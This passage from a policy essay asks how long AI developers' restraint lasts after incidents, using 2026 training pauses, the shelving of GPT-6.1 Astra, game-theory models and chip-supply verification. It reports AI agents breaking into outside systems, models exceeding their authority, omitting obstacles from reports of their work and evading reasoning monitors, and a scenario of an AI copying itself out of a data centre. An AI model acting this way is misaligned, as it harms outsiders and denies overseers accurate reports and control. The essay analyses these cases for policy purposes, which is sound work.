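Anthropic had set a stricter condition in April, before it knew about the incidents. It stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and required every repaired one to pass a new review. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

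By the companies' own accounts, they met their conditions, so none of the training pauses eroded. But no outside body had the power to stop OpenAI from resuming training, whereas Japan's nuclear regulator can refuse to let a reactor restart.

OpenAI's limit on live internet access during training has lasted longer than its pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models without such access. The limit had been in force for seven weeks by then. It may be easy to keep because developers can simulate much of what a model would do online. When Anthropic tested a deliberately misaligned model, for example, it had another model simulate the results of every action. If simulations turn out to be a poor substitute for live websites, OpenAI will have more reason to relax the limit.

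### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. In *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, Hale (2026) expected a delay, but OpenAI scrapped the model and released a successor about seven weeks later. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had been dissatisfied with how well GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its authority and how well it told users what it had done.

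Customers had good substitutes. They could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which reportedly performed nearly as well at about a fifth of the cost. Only customers who needed something better than GPT-6 Astra lost much, and some of them could turn to rival developers.

This fits the claim about substitutes, but it is very weak evidence on whether such restraint lasts, because the successor arrived before waiting could do OpenAI much harm. It would have been a much harder test if OpenAI had failed to fix the problem and kept holding back for a year while Anthropic released stronger models.

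GPT-6.2 Astra may not have met the standard that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September. According to the OpenAI document that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Poor communication about its work was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved model, so it could still be better than the shelved one. If it isn't, then even though nobody repealed a rule, OpenAI's restraint weakened between September and November.

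A developer that withholds a model from release also gives up only part of the model's value, because it can still use the model for its own research. Mills reports that some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models entirely in-house. The companies would lose sales, but the models could still help them get ahead of their rivals. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

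### Anthropic's promise and its behaviour

Restraint weakened more clearly at Anthropic, which had pledged to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One would expect this if relative value weakens restraint.

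In August Anthropic still sounded less willing to pause than OpenAI. It said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it did pause some riskier training. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, this time to *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from vast amounts of data.

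*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to safety projects. Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The planned six-week delay is already longer than either of OpenAI's main training pauses. Anthropic announced it 13 days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

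Anthropic has therefore shown more restraint since it weakened its promise than the new wording suggests. Offshore drilling in California followed a similar pattern, with no new lease sales long after Congress let its ban lapse. But a six-week delay may cost Anthropic very little. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 8% around the announcement, although newly traded shares move for many reasons. If investors or customers reward a reputation for caution, a short delay could even pay for itself.

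The November delay is also some evidence that restraint on AI can last longer than a few weeks, since Anthropic was adding to its restraint more than four months after the July intrusion. Further incidents may have kept the danger in people's minds, as repeated floods seem to have done in parts of Italy. Pressure from staff may also have helped, since many employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. These explanations are hard to separate with only two companies and a few months of evidence.

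### The American government's response

The American government let the companies decide whether to pause. A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra. In late September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) contrasts his position with that of executives who wanted to go more slowly.

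On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Outside auditors could help judge whether a developer has met its conditions for resuming work, but because the accord is voluntary, the developer can restart even if the auditor disagrees.

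Some lawmakers want stronger measures, and an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office discusses a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. The developers could end the summer's pauses whenever they liked. If a law had imposed the pauses, the developers would have needed an official's permission to resume. Their lobbying and the government's response would have been much better evidence of how hard it is to sustain restraint on AI.

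## Would an AI attack change the cost of holding back?

The incidents of 2026 did little harm, as far as is known, so the pauses that followed them are a poor guide to what would happen after a serious attack. Such an attack would frighten people much more, and in the illustrative model more fear makes restraint last longer. But it could also increase what people give up by restraining AI, because they might want AI to protect them from other AI. Fukushima made people afraid of reactors, but it didn't make electricity more useful or create a need for reactors as protection against other reactors.

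An attack could also make AI look less valuable to its owners, show rival armies what AI can do, or wreck the data centres it runs on. Some of these effects would prolong restraint and others would shorten it.

### A technology that turns on its owner

Barnett and colleagues expect restraint to fail when a technology gives those who adopt it a quick and overwhelming advantage. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, doubts that dangerous AI would give its owner any advantage. She points out that nearly everyone avoids eating sand without needing a treaty, because they know it would do them no good. If an AI system would probably destroy whoever built it, a sensible government wouldn't want it even if it had no rivals.

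Grace illustrates this with a game. Two countries each decide whether to build a powerful AI system, which costs 1. If only one country builds and the system works, that country takes 10 from the other. But if either builds, there is a chance *p* of a disaster in which each country loses 10. Grace works out the payoffs when *p* is 100% and 50%, and the same rules cover other values. If its rival holds back, a country that builds gains 9 − 20*p* on average, so building is better only when *p* is below 45%. If its rival builds, a country loses 10 by holding back and an average of 1 + 10*p* by building, so building is better when *p* is below 90%.

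| Chance of disaster | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 45% to 90% | Do what the rival does |
| Above 90% | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

In this game, an attack that raised both governments' estimate of the danger from 5% to 30% would change nothing, but one that raised it from 30% to 50% would give them a reason to stop together.

Grace made up the payoffs, which treat a disaster as ten times as bad as the cost of a research project. Human extinction would be far worse than that. If each country loses 100 in a disaster, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. The upper one stays at 90%, because a country that holds back while its rival builds suffers the disaster anyway. A worse disaster therefore makes it easier for rivals to stop together but doesn't give either more reason to stop alone. This assumes that a second project doesn't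 add to the danger. If it does, stopping alone lowers the risk.

In a more elaborate model, Grace describes a country that seems to have strong reasons to race, because its opponent does no safety work and uncontrolled AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The country should still put all its effort into safety, because half of that work also makes the opponent's system safer. The result depends on that assumption, which might fail if rivals keep their safety research secret or ignore each other's.

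Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that an AI arms race differs from an ordinary one because the AI may win instead of either side. Barnett and colleagues could accept that and still expect restraint to fail, because Grace's argument applies to systems that people believe they can't control, and developers would soon claim to have fixed the fault after an attack. How long restraint lasted would then depend on whether governments believed them.

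An attack could also make AI less useful for ordinary work. Firms already check the programs an AI agent writes for mistakes, but checking for deliberate sabotage takes longer, so the agent would save them less time. A firm would then give up less by holding back, even if it did not fear another attack.

### Would a developer stop?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, suggested in 2024 that a developer might well keep using an AI after catching it trying to escape. He imagined a company whose AI is greatly speeding up its research. The company catches the AI apparently copying itself out of the data centre, and a safety researcher asks the chief executive to switch it off. The chief executive replies that a competitor with an equally unsafe AI would then overtake them, and asks for a quick fix. The company could train the AI not to do it again, but that might only teach it to be more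 careful about getting caught. Colleagues who want to continue argue that one strange episode proves little.

Later events partly contradicted him. OpenAI stopped some training after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But OpenAI resumed the training within weeks and kept selling its models throughout. The harm also fell mainly on outsiders, and a developer whose own records or research had been destroyed might have been slower to resume.

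Shlegeris's company caught its AI before it hurt anyone, so the chief executive could decide alone. After an attack that killed people, prosecutors and legislators would also be involved, and the public would know. They might still accept the chief executive's argument about competitors, especially if the competitors were foreign.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, researchers find evidence that the leading American company's newest AI is working against them, and somebody leaks the evidence to the press. A committee has to decide whether to keep using the AI while a Chinese rival is close behind. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the committee continues and one in which it slows down. The scenario is fiction, so it can't show which is more likely, but in both endings the rival is the main argument for continuing.

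### Would people want more AI for protection?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei warned that misaligned agents might be able to build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) within six to 12 months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If such a botnet were spreading, hospitals and banks would want AI to find the flaws in their software before the botnet did. There are too few human experts to do that work everywhere at once, so a ban on using the best models would do much more harm than it would have a week earlier.

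This is an unpleasant version of what Drago calls a countermarket, in which the harm from one technology creates customers for another. According to Improve the News, some opponents of a pause go further and argue that pausing research makes the world more dangerous, because people need practical experience with AI to build defences against its misuse.

How much defenders would lose from a halt to training stronger models depends on what happened to the attacking system. If investigators deleted every copy within days, existing models could help repair the damage, and defenders would lose little from the halt. If copies survived and somebody improved them, or they improved themselves, defenders would need better models too.

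Demand for protection can also be a reason for restraint. Altman said on a podcast that AI development might have to slow down so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. If current models can find most of the flaws that future models would exploit, a halt on training gives defenders time to fix them, whereas a ban on using current models would stop defenders from finding those flaws with them.

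A government might therefore allow frontier models only for defence, though officials would then have to trust a system similar to the one that had just attacked them. A model that can find a flaw for a bank to fix can also find it for a thief, and many companies could describe their work as defensive. Exemptions for methyl bromide shrank as farmers found other treatments, but exemptions for AI defence would probably grow if attacks continued.

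### What would rivals learn?

An AI that can break into well-protected systems against its developer's wishes might do the same on military orders. An attack would therefore demonstrate AI's military value as well as its danger. The bombing of Hiroshima demonstrated both for nuclear weapons, and the fear it caused didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both reactions came after an intrusion that hurt few people. A deadlier attack might change minds, but it could also convince both governments that coming second would be too dangerous.

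Alberto thinks two American companies are far enough ahead to slow down without the West losing its lead. If he is right, the United States would lose little value relative to its rivals by slowing down slightly. But China would have less reason to join an agreement that kept it behind. The Soviet Union likewise rejected a plan that would have stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. This could give American companies time to slow down, but it makes it easier for Chinese officials to see the whole proposal as a way to hold their country back.

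### What would be left to restrain?

An AI attack might disable many data centres, and customers would then have to do without the AI that runs on them, whatever the law allowed. People would not have chosen to give it up, but the outage could make restraint easier afterwards. Firms that had gone back to human workers for three months would again have a substitute for AI, and AI companies would have less money for lobbying.

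Opponents of AI would also find it easier to block permits for new data centres than to close working ones. On 14 July, a week before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that the push for a moratorium on data centres was already "going mainstream" among House Democrats.

A shortage of data centres could also have the opposite effect, because the remaining ones would become more valuable and governments might hurry to replace those that were lost. If the attack had damaged power grids and hospitals instead, a poorer country might need cheap AI labour even more to recover.

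Disrupted trade could slow AI for longer than damage to buildings would. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a conflict that closed its ports would slow AI in many countries for years. Nobody would have chosen this slowdown, and governments would probably treat it as an emergency and try to end it as soon as possible.

### How many people die, and who gets the blame?

AI Impacts notes that Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but that much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. If people had blamed only the Soviet design, they could have kept other reactors. After an AI attack, people would face the same choice between blaming one design and rejecting the whole technology. The table gives rough guesses about how the response might vary.

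| | People blame AI in general | People blame one firm | People blame a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | Short pauses, mostly by the developers' own choice | Some customers switch to rival firms | More spending on military AI |
| Thousands of deaths | Broad limits, with exemptions for defence | The government closes the firm or takes it over | Calls for retaliation, and little support for halting alone |
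| Near-successful seizure of control | Best chance of a joint halt | A wider halt if other firms' models share the fault | A joint halt only if the foreign government feels threatened too |

Restraint aimed at one firm might last longest, because customers could switch to another developer's model and would have little reason to demand the firm's return. But it might also achieve the least, because the danger would remain if all frontier models had similar faults.

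*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes a 2025 RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a major cyberattack of uncertain origin. Their response depended heavily on whom they thought responsible. Responsibility could be hard to establish when an AI has escaped from its developer, and officials used to dealing with hostile states might suspect one of those first.

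In an autumn 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. But superhuman AI didn't exist yet, and the survey doesn't show how many people would still want restraint if it also took away the tools they use at work.

In Verfassungsblog, Maas lists features that seem to have helped countries hold back from a technology without an agreement: slow development that made no money along the way, control by a single institution, or public dislike of the technology. An attack could make the public dislike AI, but many companies would still be making money from it.

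### Two attacks in the model

The formula for how long restraint lasts shows which of these differences might matter most. In both cases below, restraint means a halt to training stronger models, and all the numbers are assumptions. In the first case, thousands of people die, the public blames AI in general, and every major country halts. In the second, an AI nearly seizes control, the government blames a foreign state, and that state keeps training.

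| | Thousands die, and all countries halt | AI nearly seizes control, and one country halts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fear at the start | 200 | 1,000 |
| Time fear takes to halve | 5 years | 5 years |
| Cost in the first year | 10 | 30 |
| Growth of the cost | 10% a year | Doubles every year |
| How long the halt lasts | 12.8 years | 4.2 years |

The second attack is five times as frightening as the first, but the halt after it lasts only a third as long, mainly because the cost of holding back grows so quickly. If that cost grew by only 10% a year, and nothing else changed, the second halt would last 15 years. Changing any one of the other assumptions has less effect. The halt would last 5 years if fear started at 2,000 instead of 1,000, 4.8 years if fear took 17 years to halve, and 5.5 years if the cost started at 10.

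Which attack produces the longer halt depends on how fast the cost of holding back grows, and here that depends mostly on whether the rival also stops. The more frightening attack produces the longer halt only if the cost of holding back after it grows by less than about 14% a year.

Doubling the cost every year is a harsh assumption. After four years the cost would be 16 times as high, but the lead of a rival that improves at a steady pace would be only four times what it was after one year. If the cost started at 30 and rose by 30 each year, the second halt would last 8.8 years, which is shorter than the first halt but much longer than the 4.2 years under doubling. Mechanize's founders would probably defend the doubling, because they expect AI to produce rapid economic growth. Grace objects to treating such pressures as limitless and a temporary halt as therefore worthless.

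### Calls to slow down together

Many people at AI companies want to make a joint slowdown possible. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, employees of several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories, and Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

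In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the July intrusion showed what badly aligned agents might do. He didn't want training to stop, but he thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety work.

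Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. A company can take only the first step alone. The second needs government support because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei accepts that it would be hard to verify whether authoritarian states were keeping their promises, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. In November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

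These calls began before the intrusion, which strengthened them. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in June that a global slowdown would "likely be a good thing". Germany had likewise agreed to give up nuclear power a decade before Fukushima. An attack may lead to restraint more easily if people have already prepared a plan.

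A joint slowdown would keep each company from losing customers to its rivals, which is the main drawback of stopping alone. It could also protect the companies already in the lead. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his appeal. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the appeal but thought research was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect outsiders from misuse, but the models could still escape.

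### Could rivals check that everyone had stopped?

A joint halt needs a way to detect cheating, and the supply chain for AI chips can be monitored to do this. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. If the few governments that oversee these companies cooperated, they could record who buys large numbers of chips. The biggest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city.

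AI Impacts thinks the history of nuclear power will be a better guide to AI if powerful AI needs large, easily tracked facilities. But it also notes that inspectors can soon tell when somebody is building a reactor, whereas a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

Copying makes restraint harder. A trained model is a set of files, and running a stolen copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. A training halt wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Rivals can also use *distillation*, training a model on a better model's answers. Willison reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, while saying that it has never advocated a ban on open models.

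The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance also falls over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, at that pace it would take about 1,600 in four years, and inspectors who could find the larger project might miss the smaller one. A halt could slow this trend if it also stopped the large experiments that researchers use to find better methods. Otherwise the halt would become harder to enforce while people's fear was fading.

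If a single AI system could threaten the whole world, a halt that stopped nine projects out of ten might leave much of the danger in place. By contrast, a ban that prevents half of all nuclear plants removes about half of the danger because, as AI Impacts points out, two plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one.
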